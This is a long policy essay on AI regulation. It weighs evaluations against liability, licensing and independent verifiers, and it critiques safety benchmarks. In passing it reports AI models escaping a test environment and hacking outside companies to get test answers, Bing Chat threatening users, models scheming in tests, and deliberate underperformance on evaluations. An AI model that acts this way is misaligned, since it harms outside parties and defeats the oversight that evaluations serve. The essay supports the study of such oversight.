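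A critic counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons on the list of supporters. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic searched for public remarks on AI by five of the MPs and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, one of the evaluators whose work Alfour considers harmful.

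The campaign shows that politicians will listen to warnings that many policy experts had told ControlAI not to give. It is weaker evidence that they will legislate. A politician risks little by signing a statement, but a law that stops companies from making money will meet organised opposition.

### Safety as permanent work

The case for institutions doesn't depend on a high chance of extinction. The computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025) that people in AI safety put too much faith in technical solutions and in the idea that one critical moment will decide whether AI goes well.

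Casper expects powerful AI to spread, as transformative technologies usually have, unless a single coalition takes control of it worldwide, which he considers unlikely. Once it spreads, some developers will be reckless or malicious. Alignment, or getting an AI system to serve its operators' intentions, is then enough for safety only if the operators are reliably responsible and AI's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe. Casper doubts that either condition will hold.

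Casper's main comparison is nuclear technology. Engineers have largely succeeded in making it do what its users want, since power stations reliably generate electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities. The world remains in danger of nuclear war because of institutions, and better engineering would not remove the threat. Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, Casper also thinks that people following the best safety practices of their time would be very unlikely to trigger an AI catastrophe. He therefore wants the field to concentrate on building governments' capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

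One commenter answered with the example of biosafety level 4, the strictest precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. These precautions are worth the effort even though some laboratories do risky work under weaker ones. One group can make them cheaper and easier to use while another campaigns for laboratories to adopt them. Casper agreed that such precautions are worth having, but he objected that alignment gets more attention than its usefulness justifies, and that progress on it can also speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

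Another commenter argued that the work would eventually end. If people learn to control AI much more capable than themselves, that AI could help them solve coordination problems that today's institutions cannot. On this view, the important period lasts a few decades at most, and much of the work in it is technical.

Casper's priorities also depend on how far the technical problem has been solved. He told commenters that developers were more likely than not already good enough at alignment, which is harder to accept after METR's 2026 findings on deception by AI agents. His point about reckless operators still holds, because they could do harm even with a perfectly obedient model. He objects mainly to alignment research, which leaves plenty of room for measurement. A government able to oversee AI would need staff who can test it.

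### How companies use evaluations in arguments about law

A company can also use testing to influence future law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) apply a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003. A mechanism of avoidance helps a company escape existing law, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright. A mechanism of change, such as lobbying, helps it get more favourable law in future. Yew and Judge argue that evaluations can also work as a mechanism of change.

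Some advocates of putting institutions first argue that companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to detect when a model has become dangerous, which makes their voluntary if-then commitments look dependable, while also describing the science of evaluation as too young to support detailed legislation. On this account, both claims are reasons for more research on evaluations, and that research then makes the voluntary commitments look more authoritative.

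Yew and Judge support this with statements from the companies. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had urged governments to help develop practices that it also called nascent. Companies also pay for some of the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a fund for independent safety research, and Meta gives academics grants to build new benchmarks.

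Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to rate generously because the banks whose bonds they rated were their customers. The comparison fits evaluators that sell private tests to developers better than it fits those funded by donations, although both may need the developer's permission to access a model.

Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless. They show how companies argued, but not that legislators were convinced, and the science may really have been immature. Still, a company can keep calling the science immature indefinitely unless someone outside the industry decides how good the tests have to be.

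Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, suggest that evaluations carry so much weight in policy partly because people talk about them as if they were technical standards. A standard is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional body. Anyone can publish an AI evaluation without that agreement. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a safety leaderboard where users can tick boxes for ethics, fairness and privacy, all subjects with their own specialists and long-running disputes.

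Abdu and Jacobs conclude that authority is moving from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts. This is a strong objection to using a fairness score. The objection is weaker for a problem such as an AI agent deceiving its user, because no older profession had the expertise to deal with it.

### An earlier case against relying on audits

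The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, raised many of these concerns in 2023 about audits of algorithms, which mostly looked for bias and other harms to consumers. Testing for extreme risks was not yet common. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce had already presented the industry's position to Congress, saying that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks.

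AI Now's main objection to audits is that they are procedures a company can carry out and count as a cost of doing business without changing its business model, whereas a clear prohibition would force it to change. Audits had also spread before anyone agreed on what auditors should look for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase broad enough to let an auditor concentrate on whatever threatens the company least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

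AI Now also worries that audits shift the work of finding harm onto researchers and affected communities, who have few resources and need data that the platform controls. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

A regulator's inspection may use the same measurements as a voluntary audit, but a bad result has legal consequences. When Australia's competition authority examined the travel site Trivago's algorithms, it checked whether the company had violated a clearly stated standard. Regulators can also draw on other evidence, including testimony from executives.

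AI Now does value audits by journalists and researchers who have no contract with the company concerned. It credits such work, including Gender Shades, a 2018 project on bias in facial analysis, with galvanising campaigns against harmful AI. Its leaders still emphasise independence. In September 2026 its co-executive director, Amba Kak, called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Related Press*.

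### Making a bad result expensive to ignore

Alfour, Casper and AI Now want different reforms, but their arguments rest on a similar view, that a company under competitive pressure will act on a bad test result only if ignoring it would cost more. Bengio and colleagues explain that ignoring it often costs the company little, because many harms fall on third parties, arrive late or are hard to trace. Delaying a release for more testing, meanwhile, risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

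An invented example shows how liability could change the decision. A company expects to earn $100 million by releasing a model now. A test reveals a flaw with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. Fixing it would reduce the chance to 1%, but the delay would cost $30 million. If the harm happens, bad publicity will cost the company $50 million of business.

| Share of the harm the company expects to pay for | Expected profit if it releases now | Expected profit if it fixes the flaw first | More profitable choice |
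|---|---|---|---|
| None | $95 million | $69.5 million | Release now |
| All | −$5 million | $59.5 million | Fix first |
| A quarter | $70 million | $67 million | Release now |

The fix would prevent $90 million of expected harm at a cost of $30 million, so society clearly gains from it. The company gains only if:

reduction in the chance of harm × (lost business + expected damages) > cost of delay

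With these numbers, it has to expect damages of more than about $283 million, or 28% of the harm. The test result is the same in every row of the table, and only the liability changes.

The bottom row shows why a liability law may not be enough. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that courts may struggle to establish who caused a harm, especially when a malicious user was involved. This company would release the flawed model if victims could win only one case in four, or if it could pay only $200 million before going bankrupt. Courts also can't enforce liability before a release, which is a particular problem when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't take the copies back.

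Liability also works badly when a company underestimates the risk. Suppose the company had no test result and put the chance of harm at 3%, falling to 1% after the fix. It would expect the fix to save only $21 million, and would release the model without it even if it had to pay for all the harm.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model in which developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. In the model, a two-stage rule leads to the best decisions, while a tax based on the harm does not. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to permit a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

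A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it. Guerreiro and colleagues give the chance of learning something as:

(users in the trial / users needed for certainty)^α

Here α is a number below 1 that describes how effective trials are. A small trial is more likely to produce information when α is lower. If α were 0.5, a trial with 1% of the users needed for certainty would have a 10% chance of producing information.

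The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* made a slightly different recommendation. It found that mandatory testing was not enough by itself, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm they caused. Both versions support the reformers' claim that testing must be backed by consequences, but in both, liability also has to be combined with testing.

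### Whether competition makes companies careless

Economists have modelled how competition affects safety for some time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who found that rival firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. If so, better measurement could reduce the pressure to race.

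In some markets, competition can increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses. In the model, competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. That may still be less than society needs, and the model describes companies that adopt AI, whereas reformers worry mostly about the developers racing to build it.

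In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea on 338 people, who played in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

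Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often participants chose unsafe development. Their opponent's last move mattered more, and they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. They were also more likely to choose it when they were falling behind. These patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. A company with lawyers and shareholders may also weigh a penalty more carefully than a player in a game.

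The experiment supports the reformers' claim about competitive pressure but raises a problem for their remedy. Making one company pay more for taking risks may achieve little if it can see a rival pulling ahead. A rule that restrains all competitors at once would address the pressure more directly, but it would have to cover foreign companies too.

### Enforcing a rule without good tests

Reformers still have to explain how officials would know that a company had broken the rules. Under a licensing law, a regulator would have to judge each company's evidence of safety. Without reliable tests, it could refuse every application or trust the companies' assurances. Refusing everything would suit Alfour, but few legislatures are likely to vote for it, and trusting the companies would bring back the problem the law was meant to solve.

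A ban on superintelligence raises a similar difficulty, because the authorities would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. They could limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than capability. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and they would have to revise the limit as developers learned to get more capability from less computing power.

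Liability requires less measurement in advance, but a court judging whether a developer took reasonable care would probably ask which tests a careful developer would have run. If no good tests existed, a company could more easily defend having run none.

Some reforms, such as whistleblower protection, depend much less on testing models. AI Now sees promise in governance audits, which require a company to document how it designs and oversees its systems. Inspectors could use those records to check whether managers had ignored a warning about a model, but only if someone had tested the model well enough to produce a warning.

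## Whether the order matters, and the case for building both together

Officials need tests to enforce an AI safety law, and a test result changes little until a company has a reason to act on it. This doesn't determine whether to start with the tests or the law. Officials need the tests by the time enforcement begins, which may be years after the law's sponsors start drafting it, so work on the two can overlap.

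### Why reform might wait for measurement

A rule written before anyone understands a risk may forbid harmless work and miss the danger. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticises several such statements. The most careful comes from Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, who want risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

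Hadfield and Clark (2023) point out in *Regulatory Markets* that drug regulators can draw on centuries of work in statistics and experimental method, and car regulators on long experience of accidents. Nobody has comparable experience with AI, and many of the methods a regulator would need do not exist yet.

Another argument is that lawmakers often act after a shock, when they have little time to design anything, so they use whatever is ready. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) soon cited both cases in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before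 Congress that would make the largest developers submit to licensed outside verifiers. California passed a law on such verifiers in September.

The idea was ready. Clark and Hadfield had proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and Freedman's nonprofit had spent two years developing its own version, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The incidents don't fully explain its progress, since Connecticut had approved a pilot scheme in May and a federal draft appeared in early June. Supporters had prepared a design for an institution, and a crisis helps a finished bill at least as much as it helps a finished benchmark, so the argument favours preparing both.

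### Starting the slowest work earliest

In May 2025 one campaigner for AI safety laws in Washington estimated how long reform would take. Congress would probably need at least six to nine months to pass even a popular bill. The responsible agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write detailed rules, and companies would get a few months to comply. A bill introduced that month with massive support might take effect around October 2027. AI safety did not have massive support, and if building that support took three years, rules would start to change companies' behaviour in about 2030.

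Most of those steps don't require a finished benchmark, and some can't be hurried later. The campaigner argued that people learn to lobby by lobbying, and that legislators' trust comes from repeated contact, which research can't replace. Delay might also make companies harder to regulate. A government whose armed forces depended on an AI company's software could not easily threaten to shut the company down.

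Some people would rather hold back to avoid provoking the industry too soon. The campaigner replied that a serious bill will draw opposition whenever it is introduced, because it is public for months before anyone votes on it.

The campaigner did not object to technical safety research, but wanted to move people out of policy research, which by the campaigner's estimate employed three people for every advocate. The case for moving staff therefore does not automatically extend to people who build evaluations. The timetable still applies to anyone who would delay reform until evaluations improve.

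Starting early also has risks. A defeated bill may persuade legislators elsewhere that the case for it was weak, and a successful measure may not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to notify the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. One reader of the campaigner's argument thought the order had helped turn a fairly neutral subject into a partisan one. The campaigner agreed that relying on one party had been careless. Early work may be better spent finding supporters in both parties than pursuing the first rule available.

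### An invented timetable

Some made-up numbers show when the order matters. Suppose a test suite takes 6 months to build and a law takes 30, which is close to the campaigner's best case for Congress. Suppose too that the suite loses half its value each year without upkeep, for example because newer models outgrow it. The share of its value left is then:

remaining value = 0.5^(months since completion / 12)

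| Plan | Law takes effect | Suite finished | Suite's value when both are in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite first, then law | Month 36 | Month 6 | 18% |
| Both start at once | Month 30 | Month 6 | 25% |
| Law starts at once, suite starts in month 24 | Month 30 | Month 30 | 100% |
| Law first, then suite | Month 30 | Month 36 | 100% |

Building the suite first delays the law by six months and gives the regulator the most outdated test. Paying for upkeep would keep the test current. Starting the suite late would also give the regulator a more current test, but nobody, including the legislators deciding how to vote, would have any results for the first two and a half years.

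If the danger arrives in month 12, no plan has a law in place. An early suite still has 71% of its value and might give a warning, though the company would be free to ignore it. If the danger arrives in month 33, only the plan that builds the suite first still has no law. By month 60, every plan has had a law for at least two years, and an early suite without upkeep has about 4% of its value left. At that point, maintaining the suite matters far more than which project started first.

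If the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month over five years, there is a 10% chance that it falls in the six-month gap. That might be a price worth paying if test results made the law much more likely to pass. Say a law started at once has a 40% chance. It would cover the last 30 of the 60 months, while a law that waited for the suite would cover only 24. To provide the same expected protection, the later law needs a 50% chance:

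40% × 30 months = 50% × 24 months = 12 months

But if both projects start at once, the first results still arrive in month 6, two years before the law takes effect. Campaigners would get much of the benefit without waiting.

The answer changes if nobody can draft the law until the suite exists. Then month 36 is the earliest possible date, and the people who want to measure first are right. If the agency needs the suite only when it starts writing detailed rules, say in month 18, testers can begin as late as month 12 without causing a delay. A law protecting whistleblowers doesn't need the suite at all, so waiting for the suite would delay that law needlessly.

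Six months is also an optimistic estimate of how long reform might have to wait for measurable safety measures. If legislators waited four years for the science of evaluation to mature, the law would take effect in month 78.

### Waiting for evidence that companies hold

Casper and colleagues worry that the wait for evidence could go on indefinitely. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues print the doctor's words beside a recent letter opposing AI regulation and a 1990 argument against acting on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which.

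The comparison is limited because the tobacco industry disputed good evidence about smoking that already existed, while the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is incomplete. An honest person could reasonably ask for more. Still, the tobacco case shows that an honest request for evidence can sound identical to a delaying tactic. Legislators can try to tell them apart by asking what evidence would be enough, and by when.

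Bommasani and colleagues proposed four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on how much AI adds to existing dangers. Casper and colleagues consider these too vague to tell when they have been reached, and suggest that existing work may already have reached them. They also object that five of the seventeen researchers behind the proposal had company ties that the article did not list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't make the argument for evidence wrong.

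The better argument for starting with institutional reform is that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers they notice, since an opponent could use the documents in court. A government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may be waiting for records that companies have good reason not to create.

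Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Uncertainty can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting serious incidents and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully met only one, by having a government AI institute. California has since passed SB 53, which requires some developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring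 independent audits, assessments*.

Companies may fear that the information they disclose will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They say less about the quality of the information. Officials learn little from a compulsory risk assessment if the tests behind it are poor, so even a process rule benefits from better evaluations soon after it takes effect.

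### Alarming results and ordinary releases

A third position is that every test should have a consequence from the start. Leicht thinks safety law would be crude without evaluations. But Leicht also doubts that more evaluation is progress as long as each uneventful release makes the next warning easier to ignore.

Evaluators contribute to this by not making clear what their results mean. Suppose they publish an alarming finding and the company releases the model anyway. If the finding shows that the model is dangerous now, they should be publicly demanding that the company stop, and staying quiet damages their credibility. If it shows only where the technology is heading, the release was acceptable and the alarm was exaggerated. Leicht believes the second is usually closer to the truth. People could then use evaluators' concern about OpenAI's o1 model, for example, as an excuse to dismiss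 a later warning about something much more dangerous.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. When a model schemes against its users in a test, those who already fear scheming take it as confirmation, while sceptics reply that the testers set the model up to do it. A legislature trying to write a threshold into law would face that argument every time a model came near the threshold.

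Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and make clear whether the finding concerns the present model or future ones. Evaluators may not want to make such judgments, so a separate body could make them.

This needs no new law and would leave a record that anyone could check against later events. Companies might ignore the recommendations too, but a legislator could do more with a list of ignored recommendations than with ambiguous scores. Leicht's account of how people become numb to warnings is plausible but has no data behind it. Repeated testing might equally teach officials to read results better.

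### Making developers defend their tests

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes consequences for weak tests as well as for bad results. According to the paper, companies typically test for dangerous abilities by having evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler stand-in tasks, and try to get the model to complete them. If the model succeeds, the company should take a precaution; otherwise, the company concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

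That conclusion rests on at least three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every important route to harm. A model that fails the stand-in task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. The tests must also have shown the model's full ability, which they may not have done if it deliberately underperformed. Predictions about future models need more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop.

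Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation based on evaluations require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the reviewers found the justifications inadequate.

Under the proposal, calling the science immature would start to count against a company, which would give it a strong reason to pay for better tests.

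The rule could be very strict. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for human misuse, where evaluators need only anticipate what malicious people could do. They see no current way to justify several of the assumptions for AI acting on its own. Reviewers who applied the standard faithfully might have to halt the most advanced development at once, which would bring the proposal close to the ban that Alfour wants. A legislature could require publication and review without the automatic halt, but then a developer who published a poor justification would face little more than embarrassment.

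### Licensed verifiers

The most developed plan for building tests and consequences together relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed to check AI systems. It grew out of "regulatory markets", a proposal by Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works at Anthropic. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the details to industry would let companies make choices about values that elected governments should make.

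In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government first sets an outcome, such as a low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations, while the government audits the regulator. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between regulators to produce better methods of oversight than a public agency would.

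Later versions change important parts of this. Under Fathom's version, companies could opt in and would get a trusted signal of safety and more legal certainty in return. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo verification every six months. California's new law gives verifiers official status but does not require anyone to hire them.

Under the plan, a legislature does not have to wait for perfected tests before passing the law, because the law specifies the outcome and leaves the methods to the verifiers. A compulsory scheme also creates paying customers for evaluation. Freedman and Hadfield think that evaluators such as METR and Apollo, along with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the necessary expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards its use.

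Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are less confident. They point to a shortage of evaluators without ties to AI companies, and add that no institution yet certifies evaluators and that the field lacks agreed ways to check whether a test measures what it should. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they would benefit from the investment in training they recommend.

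Setting an outcome is also much easier for some harms than for others. A government can compare private regulators by counting car accidents or fraudulent payments, but it can't count the catastrophes they prevented. For rare disasters, officials would have to judge private regulators by their methods, which takes the technical skill that the scheme assumes officials lack.

### The comparison with credit rating agencies

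Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks a market in verifiers would reward leniency. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares verifiers to credit rating agencies, as Yew and Judge do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, if one agency hesitated to give a package of home loans the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, as verifiers would, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused to give lenient ratings would have lost customers immediately.

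The threat of losing a licence might not deter verifiers much either. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five verifiers, so officials there might also hesitate to close one.

Customers may not correct the problem. Someone buying a building usually wants strict fire inspections because they would suffer if it burned, but a business buying AI has less reason to insist on strict checks for harms that would fall on other people.

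The government could assign verifiers at random so that companies can't choose their own, but Scholl argues that this would remove the competition that was supposed to drive better testing. Without random assignment, verifiers would compete on speed and price while doing only the minimum the government requires.

The original proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, contains a partial answer. Private regulators compete for customers, but not over how far they achieve public goals, because the government sets the level they must all meet. If that level is high enough, it is acceptable for a regulator to do no more than meet it. But officials still have to notice when a regulator falls below it, and for catastrophic risks they may not find out until it is too late.

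Kalkar and colleagues take up Scholl's comparison and would stop companies from choosing or directly paying their verifiers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the verifiers. Neither companies nor verifiers would help govern the fund. It would also give grants for new testing methods and new verifiers, so progress would depend less on competition for clients. In the United States, drug manufacturers' fees have similarly helped pay for government reviews of medicines since 1992. The proposal answers much of Scholl's objection by giving up much of the market for verification, and it makes the administrator's quality critical.

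Kalkar and colleagues would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If officials counted that finding against the company, the company couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to check carefully. This works less well for a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the insurer too. Insurance also creates a new problem of order, since insurers may need trusted outside assessments first. Freedman and Hadfield say the lack of such assessments is why insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI risks.

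A staged start could ease that problem. Kalkar and colleagues would first license verifiers on qualities that officials can already check, such as expertise and quality control, then require validated testing methods as researchers develop them. Illinois took another approach in its law of July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large AI developers starting in 2028. This gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare and developers a fixed date.

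## How well evaluations and benchmarks measure safety

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will protect people only if the tests they rely on measure safety. If a test mostly measures something else, a good score gives officials and buyers false confidence, and there is less reason to build such tests before working on reform.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks miss. Models trained with more computing power usually do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. If their safety scores rise for the same reason, a company can present a bigger model as a safer one without doing any safety work.

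Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them all on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on benchmark 12)

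The method itself chooses the weights, w. The resulting number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%. They counted any correlation under 40% as low.

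| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

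Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capability. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong, and more capable models are better at this. MACHIAVELLI tests how a model behaves, and more capable models tended to behave worse.

The formula used to score a property can matter as much as which property is measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, because it also improves when the model gets more answers right. A measure of only calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

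Companies sometimes report the wrong score as evidence of safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions that can elicit stereotyped answers and another set with enough information to answer correctly. The second set is included for comparison, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that developers such as Google DeepMind nevertheless presented higher scores on this set as a safety result.

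A high correlation with capabilities suggests that a property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers could spend their time on something else. The property can still be important, as truthfulness is, because people are better off with truthful models. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave out scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

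### Later audits of benchmarks

Some newer tests, such as *PropensityBench*, measure something separate from capability. Researchers have since found other reasons to interpret safety scores cautiously.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get:

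F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

That score beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A formula that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge and was among the worst at resisting hidden instructions. A model gets credit on AgentHarm for failing to finish a harmful task, whatever the reason, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks testing different behaviour, rather than to a flaw in any one of them. It is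 therefore a mistake to use one of them as a general measure of an agent's safety.

The researchers' early results show that correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. With seven models, good performance on AgentHarm appeared to go with poor performance on R-Judge, at a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

A single benchmark can also mix several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, which combines five benchmarks into one score. Four of them appear to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. On three of those four, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, so the results barely distinguish one model from another, a problem known as saturation.

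The fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single trait, a general tendency to refuse, could explain how 81 AI models responded to its items. They fitted statistical models to some of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best single-trait version had a prediction error of 0.322. Using separate traits for direct requests, requests set within a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. A quarter of HarmBench's items concern copyright, so two AI models with the same score could pose very different dangers.

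The people who build benchmarks have doubts too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those working in industry based their own safety decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) rather than on published benchmarks. One interviewee had published a benchmark and never learned whether anyone used it. Another, who worked on mental health, said that repeated training sessions and rounds of labelling were needed because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

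Five interviews can't represent a whole field, and these developers worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, where people's values differ more than they do on whether a model can hack a server. But if their experience is typical, funding another public benchmark may have little influence on the companies it is meant to improve.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded each one by hand, recording which risks it covers, how it expresses the size of a risk and how it connects its score to real-world harm. They took their standards from risk management, safety engineering and measurement theory.

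| Shortcoming | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks with known triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail results | 166 | 79% |
| Tests isolated, single exchanges | 143 | 68% |

Most benchmarks test for dangers researchers already understand, so a model can pass them and still fail in a new way. Only two of the 210 benchmarks tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Tests of single exchanges miss harm that develops over a long conversation, and pass-or-fail scoring can count a mild insult and real help with a weapon as equal failures. Just 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

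Yu and colleagues treat these counts as indications of a trend, since coding by hand is imprecise. The counts also weight obscure and popular benchmarks equally, so they don't show how good the most influential tests are.

The review proposes ten improvements to benchmarks. Three would widen coverage by having designers state what their benchmark leaves out, search for new failures with more open-ended methods, and include familiar weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Another three concern the size of a risk. They would have designers adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty, with a safety margin for whatever the test can't detect.

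The remaining four would make scores correspond more closely to the real world. Designers would define each harm and state whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models and tests, draw test cases from real use, and keep revising the benchmark with help from affected communities.

The adjustment for real requests is simple:

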